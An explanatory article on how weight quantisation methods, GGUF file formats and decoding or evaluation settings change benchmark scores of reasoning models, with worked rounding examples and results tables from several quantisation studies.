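# How quantisation and limited evaluation settings affect benchmark results for reasoning models

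## What is decided before a reasoning benchmark is run

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, often over many pages, before it answers. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers that a program can check, and they usually publish the result as one percentage. That percentage also depends on choices the evaluator makes before the run: how many bits store each of the model's numbers, how the software picks words from the model's predictions, how much text the model may write, and how many times to repeat the benchmark.

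Many people who test open models (models whose weights anyone can download) work on a single graphics card, and its limits determine some of these decisions. They shrink the model by quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits, and then run it under one or a few settings. Both choices can change the score, and both limit what can be concluded from it about the model it is reported for.

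### Tokens, logits and the chain of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

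A whole answer is therefore a long series of picks, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write this as

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token in position $i$. The part after the bar is what matters here. Each token depends on every token before it, including the ones that came out of the model itself a moment ago, so a different pick early on changes the probabilities for everything that follows. In a reply of twenty tokens there is little room for this. Reasoning models write thousands.

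Most of the thousands of tokens a reasoning model generates belong to the chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the first version of a well-known open reasoning model with a template that puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. A benchmark program normally skips the reasoning and compares only the final answer with the key. However, the model's answer follows from its reasoning, so an early mistake there can still change the result.

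### Decoding settings

The decoding settings determine how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. Evaluators usually use two controls to adjust the probabilities before sampling.

One of them is temperature. It divides every logit by a number $t$ before the softmax, so that the token with logit $u_i$ gets the probability

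$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}.$$

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00. These add up to 12.87, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 57.4%, 34.8% and 7.8%. At temperature 0.5 the logits double to 4.0, 3.0 and 0.0, the exponentials become 54.60, 20.09 and 1.00, and the probabilities become 72.1%, 26.5% and 1.3%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the lower temperature makes the first token more likely and the other two less likely. The third token's probability falls most proportionally, by a factor of about six. If a chain of thought contained 150 choices like this one, sampling would take the third token about twelve times at temperature 1 and about twice at temperature 0.5.

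As $t$ approaches zero, the leading token's share approaches 100%, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0". At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software handles that value separately. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, setting the temperature to zero selects greedy decoding and turns off the second control.

The second control is top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling. Their worry was the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together carry enough weight to derail a text. Top-p cuts the tail off. The software goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches a threshold $p$. If $V^{(p)}$ is the set of tokens it has collected by then, and $p'$ their combined probability, the new probabilities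 are

$$P'(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/p' & \text{if } x \in V^{(p)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first two tokens in the example have a combined probability above the 0.9 threshold at either temperature (92.2% and 98.7%), so sampling excludes the third token and divides its probability between the other two.

| Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 |
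|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 57.4% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 26.5% | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| 0.0 | 7.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

Temperature and top-p interact. If the top-p threshold is raised to 0.95, the combined probability of the first two tokens is below it at temperature 1, so the third token is kept. At temperature 0.5, their combined probability reaches the threshold and the third token is removed. This assumes that the software applies temperature before top-p. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the reverse order, in which the third token would be kept at both temperatures. "Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95" can therefore refer to two slightly different procedures.

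Sampling also needs random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called the random seed. The same seed reproduces the same text only if the probabilities are also exactly the same, which is harder to achieve than one might expect because of rounding. A different seed gives a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer.

The last thing to decide is the output limit, the largest number of tokens the model may write before the software cuts it off. The chain of thought counts towards this limit. A model that reaches it mid-argument has usually not given an answer and so gets no credit, however sound the argument was. DeepSeek-AI set the limit at 32,768 tokens. The default in vLLM is 16, so anyone who tests a reasoning model with it has to set a higher limit, either deliberately or by copying someone else's script.

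Evaluators use different settings, and the resulting scores end up side by side in comparison tables. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind published scores on one mathematics contest, AIME 2024. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large one were tested at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and 64 answers per question. The developers of Bespoke-Stratos used temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and five answers per question. Oat-Zero was tested with greedy decoding, a limit of 3,000 tokens and one answer per question.

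### The score and the benchmarks

The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. Because sampling makes a single try a matter of luck, evaluators often take several answers per question and average. With $k$ answers, and $p_i$ equal to 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* is

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

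for each question, and the benchmark score is the mean over all questions. A model that gets one question right four times out of four and another once out of four has a pass@1 of 62.5% on the pair. DeepSeek-AI took 64 answers per AIME question, which puts 1,920 answers behind the score for a 30-question contest. An evaluator who takes one answer per question has 30, and may also call the result pass@1. Both are estimating the same quantity, but the first estimate is far steadier.

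A run is one pass over all the questions with one seed. A configuration is the full set of choices used for a run: precision, decoding settings, prompt, software and hardware.

Six benchmarks come up again and again in work on quantised reasoning models.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students. The MAA, the association that organises it, sets 15 questions per sitting, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, and holds two sittings. That makes 30 questions a year, each worth 3.3 percentage points.
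- AIME-120 pools four years of the contest. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, put together the 120 problems from 2022 to 2025 to make the results less jumpy.
- MATH-500 has 500 problems from the larger MATH benchmark, in algebra, geometry, number theory and other fields. EvalScope's *MATH-500* lists five difficulty levels.
- GSM8K consists of school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released about 8,500, of which 7,500 are for training and roughly 1,000 for testing.
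- GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of a set of 448. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, a question qualified only if both expert checkers got it right and most skilled non-experts got it wrong. Blind guessing scores 25%.
- LiveCodeBench asks for working programs. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, gathered 511 problems from programming contests and count one as solved only if the program passes every test, about 17 per problem on average.

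Two LiveCodeBench scores may be based on different problems, because the benchmark's makers keep adding problems and evaluators can choose which to include. EvalScope's *live code bench* counts 1,055 in the latest release, and the wiki systems-analysis.ru dates them to between May 2023 and April 2025. Each problem has a release date, so evaluators can exclude any that might have been in a model's training data. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, used only problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

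The strongest models score close to the maximum on some of these tests. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* shows a top score of 99.4%, and Vals AI, a testing company, has archived its LiveCodeBench ranking. Small open models still miss enough questions to be distinguished by their scores, which is probably why quantisation studies keep using these tests.

### Why evaluators cut corners

The first obstacle is memory. A model with 32 billion parameters, the trained numbers that a developer releases, needs 64 GB for its weights alone at 16 bits (two bytes) each. A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 GB. At 4 bits each, the weights take 16 GB, and the extra data needed to decode them brings the total to about 17 GB. (Liu and colleagues quantise weights in groups of 128, each with its own scale.) Parts of the model that stay at 16 bits can add a little more. The 4-bit copy therefore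 fits on the card with perhaps 7 GB to spare. Most of that goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and grows with every token of the chain of thought. The owner of such a card often has to test a quantised copy or not test the model at all.

Then there is time. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how a model behaves across the decoding settings, and tries temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and top-p values likewise. That is 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. Let each get ten runs of a 30-question AIME, at an average of 15,000 tokens per answer:

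$$121 \times 10 \times 30 \times 15{,}000 = 544.5 \text{ million tokens.}$$

This takes 6.3 days on hardware that produces 1,000 tokens a second across all the answers in progress. One run at one setting uses 450,000 tokens and takes seven and a half minutes.

Of the 121 combinations in the grid above, 21 are equivalent to greedy decoding, because top-p has no effect at temperature 0 and the lowest top-p setting leaves only the leading token at any temperature. Removing the duplicates saves about a day. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one control at a time and held the other fixed. On this grid, that approach takes 21 combinations. At ten runs each, they require 94.5 million tokens, or about 26 hours, but the other 100 combinations remain untested.

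Other choices increase the running time again. Using AIME-120 instead of a single year's questions multiplies it by four. Running the full grid on both the quantised copy and the original doubles it, to 12.6 days for the 30-question version, and the original needs hardware that the evaluator may not have. Given these demands, one run on a 4-bit copy at the developer's recommended settings is sensible for many purposes.

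### Two questions about one score

An evaluator might download a 4-bit copy of a 32-billion-parameter model, run it once on one year's AIME at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and publish the percentage score under the model's name.

A benchmark result may name a model but come from a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded versions of the 16-bit weights the developer released. The copy's score describes the released model only to the extent that rounding left its answers unchanged. Checking this requires running the copy and a reference model with all other settings the same. The reference is usually the released weights in a 16-bit format called BF16.

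The evaluator tested only one combination of temperature, top-p and output limit, so her results may not represent the model's performance at other settings. People who use the model at temperature 1, or with a limit of 8,000 tokens, are using a configuration she did not measure. This would still be true if she had had enough memory for the full 16-bit weights.

Measuring the effect of quantisation does not reveal the effect of the evaluation settings, or vice versa. Testing the reference model at a single setting does not show how it would score at others, and testing only the 4-bit copy across all the settings does not show whether the original would respond to temperature in the same way. With 30 questions and one run, a lucky or unlucky seed can also produce a gap that looks like damage from quantisation or an effect of temperature, or hide a real one.

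## How quantisation changes a model's numbers

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. A 4-bit number can take 2⁴ = 16 values, so each weight in a 4-bit copy of a BF16 model is limited to one of sixteen levels. BF16 is itself fairly coarse, but its neighbouring values between 0.25 and 0.5 are only about 0.002 apart. The sixteen levels are usually much further apart, and their spacing depends on which weights share them.

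### From range to rounded weight

Uniform quantisation, the most common scheme, spaces the levels evenly. The software takes a group of weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and divides the range between them into equal steps. For $b$ bits, Liu and colleagues define the step size as

$$s = \frac{\max(W) - \min(W)}{2^b - 1}.$$

With 4 bits the divisor is 15, because sixteen levels have fifteen gaps between them. To store a weight $w$, the software divides it by $s$, rounds to the nearest integer and adds an offset $z$, the zero point, so that the stored codes run from 0 to 15. To use the weight later, it reverses the shift and the division. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, write this in a form equivalent to

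$$q = \text{clip}\!\left(\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z),$$

where $z$ is $-\min(W)/s$ as a whole number, and "clip" forces any code outside the range back to its nearest end.

In a group whose weights run from -0.30 to 0.45, the range is 0.75, the step is 0.05 and the zero point is 6. A weight of 0.11 is 2.2 steps, which rounds to 2, and adding the zero point gives the code 8. Decoding the 8 gives 0.05 × (8 - 6) = 0.10. Rounding changes a weight in this group by at most half a step, or 0.025.

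If the largest weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45 and the others stayed the same, the range would double to 1.50 and the step would double too.

| Original weight | Code, step 0.05 | Restored | Code, step 0.10 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.30 | 0 | -0.30 | 0 | -0.30 |
| -0.16 | 3 | -0.15 | 1 | -0.20 |
| 0.06 | 7 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 8 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.26 | 11 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 |
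| 0.45, then 1.20 | 15 | 0.45 | 15 | 1.20 |

The outlier is stored exactly, but three of the four weights in the middle are now off by 0.04 instead of 0.01, and 0.06 and 0.11 now round to the same number. The codes from 9 to 14 are unused because no weight lies between 0.45 and 1.20. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation for the average squared rounding error, $s^2/12$, where $s$ is the step. Doubling the step multiplies this error by four, and each extra bit divides it by about four. One large weight has therefore reduced the precision of the rest of the group by roughly one of its four bits.

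A symmetric version fixes the zero point at 0 and sets the step to the largest absolute weight divided by $2^{b-1} - 1$, which is 7 for 4 bits. It stores one fewer number per group, but it wastes levels when the weights extend further on one side of zero than the other. The original group would get a step of 0.064 instead of 0.05.

### Why a 4-bit file has more than 4 bits per weight

Quantisation software limits the damage from outliers by giving each small group of weights its own step. If a row of 4,096 weights shared one step, a single outlier would make the rounding coarser for the other 4,095. Liu and colleagues use groups of 128, so an outlier affects only the other 127 weights in its group.

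Each group of weights needs its own scale (the stored step size) and zero point. If these take 16 and 4 bits, they add 20/128 = 0.16 bits per weight in groups of 128, bringing the total for 4-bit weights to 4.16. In groups of 32, they would add 0.63. Smaller groups make rounding more accurate but take more memory.

Quantisers also leave some parts of the model unquantised. Lv and colleagues keep the layer that turns tokens into numbers and the layer that produces the logits at 16 bits. The "4" in "4-bit" is the number of bits in each code for most of the weights, and the average number of bits per weight over the whole file is always somewhat higher.

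### Weights, activations and the key-value cache

An evaluator can quantise a model's weights, its key-value cache and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. The usual shorthand lists the bits for each. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8KV8 means 8 bits for all three. Some authors add the group size, so W3G128 means 3-bit weights in groups of 128.

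Quantising the weights shrinks the file and the amount of data the processor has to read for every token. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the software normally converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying. In the speed tests in llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation, a common 4-bit format raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's writing speed from 29 to 72 tokens a second but made it read prompts about 11% slower. The program has to go through all the weights for each token it writes, but it reads a prompt in large batches, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. Reasoning models spend nearly all their time writing, so quantisation speeds them up a lot.

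Quantising the activations as well lets the processor multiply low-precision numbers directly, which saves computation. This is harder to do well because activations change with every input and can contain very large outliers, while the weights are fixed and software can analyse them in advance. Liu and colleagues compute a separate activation scale for each token.

Quantising the cache saves memory on long answers. A 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token uses 262 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, so a chain of thought of 32,768 tokens needs 8.6 GB. The 24 GB card from the earlier example had about 7 GB left after loading a 4-bit copy, so the longest answers wouldn't fit. An 8-bit cache would need 4.3 GB and would fit.

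### What each method does about the error

A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If quantisation turns the weights $w_i$ into $\hat{w}_i$, the layer's output changes by

$$\sum_i (\hat{w}_i - w_i)\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs, which are activations from the layer before. An error on a weight therefore matters in proportion to its input, and errors of opposite sign can cancel. Round-to-nearest, the plain procedure in the worked example, makes no use of either fact. It needs no data and is very quick.

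GPTQ exploits this cancelling by rounding a layer's weights in sequence and, after each one, adjusting the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. The size of the adjustment depends on which inputs tend to rise and fall together, which GPTQ estimates from sample text and represents as a matrix called the Hessian. In the coarse group above, 0.06 rounds up to 0.10, an error of 0.04. If the weight 0.26 always receives the same input as the 0.06 weight, GPTQ can lower it to 0.22 before rounding it to 0.20. The two restored weights then add up to 0.30, compared with 0.32 in the original and 0.40 under round-to-nearest. The layer's output is closer to the original than under round-to-nearest, even though the second weight is further from its true value.

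AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantisation, reduces the size of the inputs to the most important weights. According to the documentation from Qwen, which develops a large family of open models, the method uses activations to find these weights and scales them to preserve them through rounding. If a weight is doubled and its input is halved, their product stays the same, but the weight's rounding error counts half as much. For example, a weight of 0.06 becomes 0.12, rounds to 0.10 and acts as 0.05. The scaling has a limit, because a weight that grows too large becomes the outlier in its own group.

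SmoothQuant applies the same exchange in the other direction, to make activations easier to quantise. Suppose one input regularly reaches 60 while the others stay around 1. A symmetric 8-bit scale for all of them has steps of 60/127 = 0.47, so an input of 0.2 rounds to zero. Dividing the large input by 8 and multiplying its weights by 8 leaves the product unchanged and reduces the step to 0.06. This makes the weights harder to quantise, but they were easier to quantise than the activations to begin with.

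QuaRot spreads an outlier across many values by rotating the list of numbers before quantising it. A suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value and therefore the step size. If the software rotates the weights in the same way, the sum of products doesn't change. FlatQuant replaces the fixed rotation with a transformation fitted to each layer using sample text, which takes longer to prepare but can suit the layer better. Among the methods they tested, Liu and colleagues recommend AWQ for quantising weights alone, QuaRot for the cache, and FlatQuant when both weights and activations use few bits.

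### Calibration data

GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and FlatQuant rely on sample text called calibration data. The software runs the original model on this text and records the activations. It then limits the error in the weights that the model used heavily on the text, while allowing more error in those it used less.

Qwen's documentation advises choosing calibration text that represents the target domain. For a reasoning model that presumably means long worked solutions, but much calibration text comes from Wikipedia, which contains hardly any. Lv and colleagues calibrated a small reasoning model at 3 bits with either Wikipedia text or mathematics problems, then trained the quantised model further on one or the other. Using mathematics at both stages gave the best accuracy on MATH-500. A copy calibrated on mathematics and then trained on Wikipedia started well, but dropped sharply and never returned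 to its starting level. Their comparison mixes calibration with training, so it can't show how much calibration text matters on its own. Still, "GPTQ, 4-bit" is an incomplete description of a model, since two people can follow the same method with different calibration texts and get different weights.

### GGUF files

People who run models at home mostly encounter quantisation when choosing which file to download. The files are in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, lists Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All among the other tools that use GGUF. One model may come in a dozen versions with names such as Q4_0, Q4_K_M and IQ4_XS, all of which people call 4-bit.

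The oldest of these, the legacy formats, apply round-to-nearest to blocks of 32 weights. Q4_0 stores one 16-bit scale per block, so each block takes 16 bytes of codes and 2 bytes of scale, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_1 adds a 16-bit minimum, which serves the same purpose as a zero point, and takes 5.0 bits per weight. llama.cpp's *Tensor Encoding Schemes* lists both as 4 bits because its table leaves out the scales of the legacy formats.

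K-quants save space by quantising the scales too. Q4_K collects eight blocks of 32 weights into a super-block of 256. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and the super-block has two 16-bit numbers for decoding them:

$$\frac{256 \times 4 + 8 \times (6 + 6) + 2 \times 16}{256} = 4.5 \text{ bits per weight.}$$

Q4_K stores a minimum for every block, as Q4_1 does, but is the same size as Q4_0. *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance* (Davidsson and Nugues, 2026) describes the block scales as 8-bit numbers, which is correct for the 6-bit format Q6_K but not for Q4_K. The I-quants, a later family, take their levels from a fixed table instead of spacing them evenly. One of them, IQ4_XS, uses 4.25 bits per weight.

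The last letter of a K-quant's name, S, M or L (small, medium or large), identifies a recipe for the whole file that gives more bits to the more sensitive weights. The recipes are in llama.cpp's source file *llama-quant.cpp*. For most models, Q4_K_M uses Q4_K as its base but stores two kinds of weight matrix in Q6_K in about half the layers: the one that produces the "values" in the attention mechanism, and the last one in each feed-forward block. These layers are the first eighth, the last eighth and every third one in between. Q4_K_S increases the precision of the same matrices only in the early layers, and only to 5 bits. Both store the output layer in Q6_K. If a matrix's rows can't be divided into super-blocks of 256, the program uses another format and prints a warning.

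These choices show up in the sizes that llama.cpp's developers report for Llama-3.1-8B:

| File | Bits per weight in the base format | Average over the file | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ4_XS | 4.25 | 4.46 | 4.17 GiB |
| Q4_K_S | 4.5 | 4.67 | 4.36 GiB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.5 | 4.89 | 4.58 GiB |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.50 | 7.95 GiB |
| F16 | 16 | 16.00 | 14.96 GiB |

Kurt lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, but that figure covers only its base format. The average across the whole file is the right figure for working out whether the file will fit.

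GGUF's version of calibration is the importance matrix, or imatrix. A llama.cpp tool creates it by running the model over a text file and adding up the squared activations that each part of a weight matrix receives. The quantiser then prioritises reducing errors on the weights with high totals. An imatrix is optional for K-quants, though the documentation strongly recommends it. Using one can also change the format in which some weights are stored, so two files with the same label can differ in layout as well as rounding. For example, IQ4_XS uses 5-bit storage for some of the early feed-forward weights when there is no imatrix, and Q4_0 moves its early feed-forward weights to Q4_1 when there is one.

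Labels also change meaning over time. llama.cpp's *Quantization improvements for k_quants*, a code change from 2023, gave more bits to the first two layers in Q4_K_S. A Llama 2 model's file grew by less than 1%, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sample text, fell from 6.00 to 5.91. The recipe has changed again since. Users can also override it by storing every matrix in one format, choosing a format for a particular matrix, or starting from an already quantised file. According to the documentation, the last option can severely reduce quality.

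Perplexity is a better guide than the names to how much these differences matter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Sagrista's *GGUF quantization guide* lists perplexity increases over the original of 0.05 for Q4_K_M, 0.11 for Q4_K_S and 0.25 for Q4_0. The largest increase is nearly five times the smallest, though all three files count as 4-bit. Perplexity on ordinary prose doesn't reliably predict how many more AIME questions a model will get wrong, but it is good evidence that the files aren't interchangeable. A benchmark report should give the exact file, its maker and, if possible, a checksum.

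GGUF stores only quantised weights, but according to Kurt, some of llama.cpp's routines briefly round the activations to 8 bits during multiplication. A GGUF copy and a W4A16 copy in vLLM may therefore differ in their arithmetic as well as their weights.

### Training a model to live with rounding

The methods described so far are all post-training quantisation, which is applied to a model that has already been trained. In quantisation-aware training, the model is trained with rounded weights so that it can adapt to them.

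At each training step, the software rounds the weights, converts them back to 16-bit numbers and uses those to compute the model's output. It also keeps the unrounded weights and updates them. Training normally updates each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. With rounding, that effect would almost always be zero, because a tiny change seldom alters the rounded value. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, is to calculate the update as if the rounding weren't there. In the group with step 0.05, a weight of 0.11 rounds to 0.10. Many small updates may push it past 0.125, and then it rounds to 0.15.

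The way a quantised model is trained makes a large difference. Lv and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions with knowledge distillation, in which the quantised model learns to match the original's probabilities for every token. For a 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, distillation brought the average score over three mathematics benchmarks to 73.6%, against 61.5% for fine-tuning and 82.9% for the BF16 original. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, worked after distillation but achieved almost nothing when they applied it to a small model straight after round-to-nearest quantisation, because the damaged model produced too few correct answers to reward.

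A copy made this way has had extra training as well as rounding, so any gap between its score and the original's reflects both. The extra training could even raise the copy's score on subjects that the training data covered.

### Models released in low precision

Some developers now do this training themselves and release only the low-precision result. OpenAI did so with its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The experts' weights make up more than 90% of the parameters, and OpenAI post-trained the models with these weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. The larger model fits on a single 80 GB graphics card, and the smaller runs in 16 GB of memory.

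MXFP4 is a floating-point format. As Hugging Face's *What's MXFP4?* (2025) explains, each value has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so they are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Every 32 values share an 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per value.

According to NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview*, the rest of the model is in BF16, and OpenAI's reference program converts all the weights to BF16 before using them. This conversion adds no detail to the experts' 4-bit values, so a file of the converted weights would be about four times the size of the released one but no more precise, even if someone called it the full-precision version. OpenAI's README states that all its evaluations used the MXFP4 weights, so its published scores are for those weights.

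Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, took a similar approach with a different format. According to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, thinking models write such long outputs that quantisation often causes large performance losses, so the company used quantisation-aware training to put the experts' weights in INT4, a 4-bit integer format. It reports roughly double the generation speed, and all its benchmark results are for the INT4 model. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* puts the download at 594 GB, compared with about 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct.

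Moonshot again released INT4 weights for the successor model, Kimi K2.6. The largest file in the *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* collection averages 4.55 bits per weight, and its maker calls it "full size" because it matches the official release. For an ordinary BF16 model, a file with that average would be one of the compressed options. Other people then make further versions, such as VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a 2026 conversion of Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights in groups of 128 and 8-bit floating-point activations.

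The right reference for any such conversion is the format in which the developer released and tested the model. For a Q4_K_M copy of gpt-oss, a BF16 expansion also works, because it holds the same values as the release, though it takes more memory. But the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of going from 16 bits to 4, because OpenAI had already done most of that rounding, and trained the model around it, before releasing the weights. The Q4_K_M copy rounds them a second time, to levels that don't match the first. llama.cpp has a file type that avoids this for the experts by keeping them in MXFP4, but it stores most of the other weight matrices in 8-bit Q8_0, where OpenAI's release has BF16.

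## How much reasoning accuracy quantised models lose

Reasoning models that use 8-bit numbers throughout score about the same as their 16-bit originals. With 4-bit weights they usually lose a point or two on the average of several benchmarks, and with 3-bit weights they lose from almost nothing to more than 25 points. The loss within that range depends on the quantisation method, the model and the task.

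### Seven models from 8 bits down to 3

In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran the widest comparison, covering seven models. Six are distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training existing models on solutions written by its large R1 model. Four of these started from Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The seventh, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They tested each model and its quantised copies on AIME-120, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Every AIME-120 score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 120, so each probably comes from a single run.

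The table gives the change in the five-benchmark average, in percentage points, for whichever method did best at each precision.

| Model | BF16 average | W8A8KV8 | W4A16 | W3A16 | W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 48.7 | +1.0 | -1.4 | -10.7 | -10.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 63.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 | -4.5 | -10.4 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 71.9 | +1.0 | -1.6 | -2.8 | -4.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 74.5 | +0.6 | -0.8 | -3.2 | -2.3 |
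| Distilled Llama 8B | 59.7 | +0.8 | -1.6 | -13.4 | -5.8 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 74.1 | +0.4 | -2.6 | -7.2 | -3.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | +1.2 | -0.1 | -2.2 | -0.8 |

The 8-bit column contains only gains, although rounding a model's numbers shouldn't make it better at mathematics. This is probably because Liu and colleagues tried two or three 8-bit methods on each model and the column shows the best score, which tends to be inflated by chance. Some of the individual methods did worse than the unquantised model. SmoothQuant lowered the 1.5B model's score by 4.4 points and the distilled 32B model's by 1.6. The other columns also understate the loss a user should expect, since anyone who downloads a quantised copy gets one method and can't choose the best-scoring one afterwards.

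With 4-bit weights, most losses were small even without the selection. Liu and colleagues quantised each of seven models twice, once with AWQ and once with GPTQ, and ten of the fourteen copies lost less than 2 points. Three of the other four were copies of Llama models.

Storing the key-value cache at 4 bits with QuaRot lowered scores by less than 1 point on all five models with 8 billion parameters or more. Scores fell sharply on the two smallest Qwen models, and the 7B model's average dropped from 63.3 to 6.3. The key and value layers of these two models add very large constants to their outputs, and the resulting outliers increase the rounding step for all the other values. A simplified version of KVQuant, another cache method, rounds the values before the layer adds the constants, and it lowered the two models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.7 points.

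The results in the last column depend heavily on FlatQuant, which did best on every model when weights, activations and cache were all quantised to 4 bits. MXFP4 lost between 12 and 60 points in the same test. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models with MXFP4, but Liu and colleagues applied it to models that had already been trained, and also used it for their activations and caches.

### Five methods on newer models

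In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 thinking models from 2025, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. They quantised only the weights, in groups of 128. Besides round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ, they tried HQQ, which needs no calibration data, and ParoQuant, which rotates pairs of values to flatten outliers. The models answered the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and 100 questions from each of the other benchmarks. They answered each question once, with greedy decoding. The reasoning average covers AIME, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, BBH (mixed multi-step problems) and MBPP (programming problems).

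| Weights | Qwen3-4B, AIME | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-30B, AIME | Qwen3-30B, average | Phi-4, AIME | Phi-4, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 86.7 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 50.0 | 61.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 33.5 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 73.3 | 71.6 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 53.3 | 36.2 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 80.0 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 74.1 | 53.3 | 34.4 |
| 4-bit HQQ | 70.0 | 70.7 | 86.7 | 77.3 | 60.0 | 38.7 |
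| 4-bit ParoQuant | 80.0 | 72.8 | – | – | – | – |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 63.3 | 67.1 | 83.3 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 20.0 | 45.7 | 73.3 | 68.4 | 50.0 | 36.5 |
| 3-bit HQQ | 26.7 | 55.4 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 |
| 3-bit ParoQuant | 43.3 | 66.4 | – | – | – | – |

The small Qwen3 model solved 23 of 30 AIME problems (76.7%) in BF16, 24 (80.0%) after 4-bit AWQ, 15 (50.0%) after 4-bit round-to-nearest and 6 (20.0%) after 3-bit AWQ. The one-problem difference between BF16 and 4-bit AWQ is not meaningful, but the model solved eight fewer problems than in BF16 after 4-bit round-to-nearest and seventeen fewer after 3-bit AWQ.

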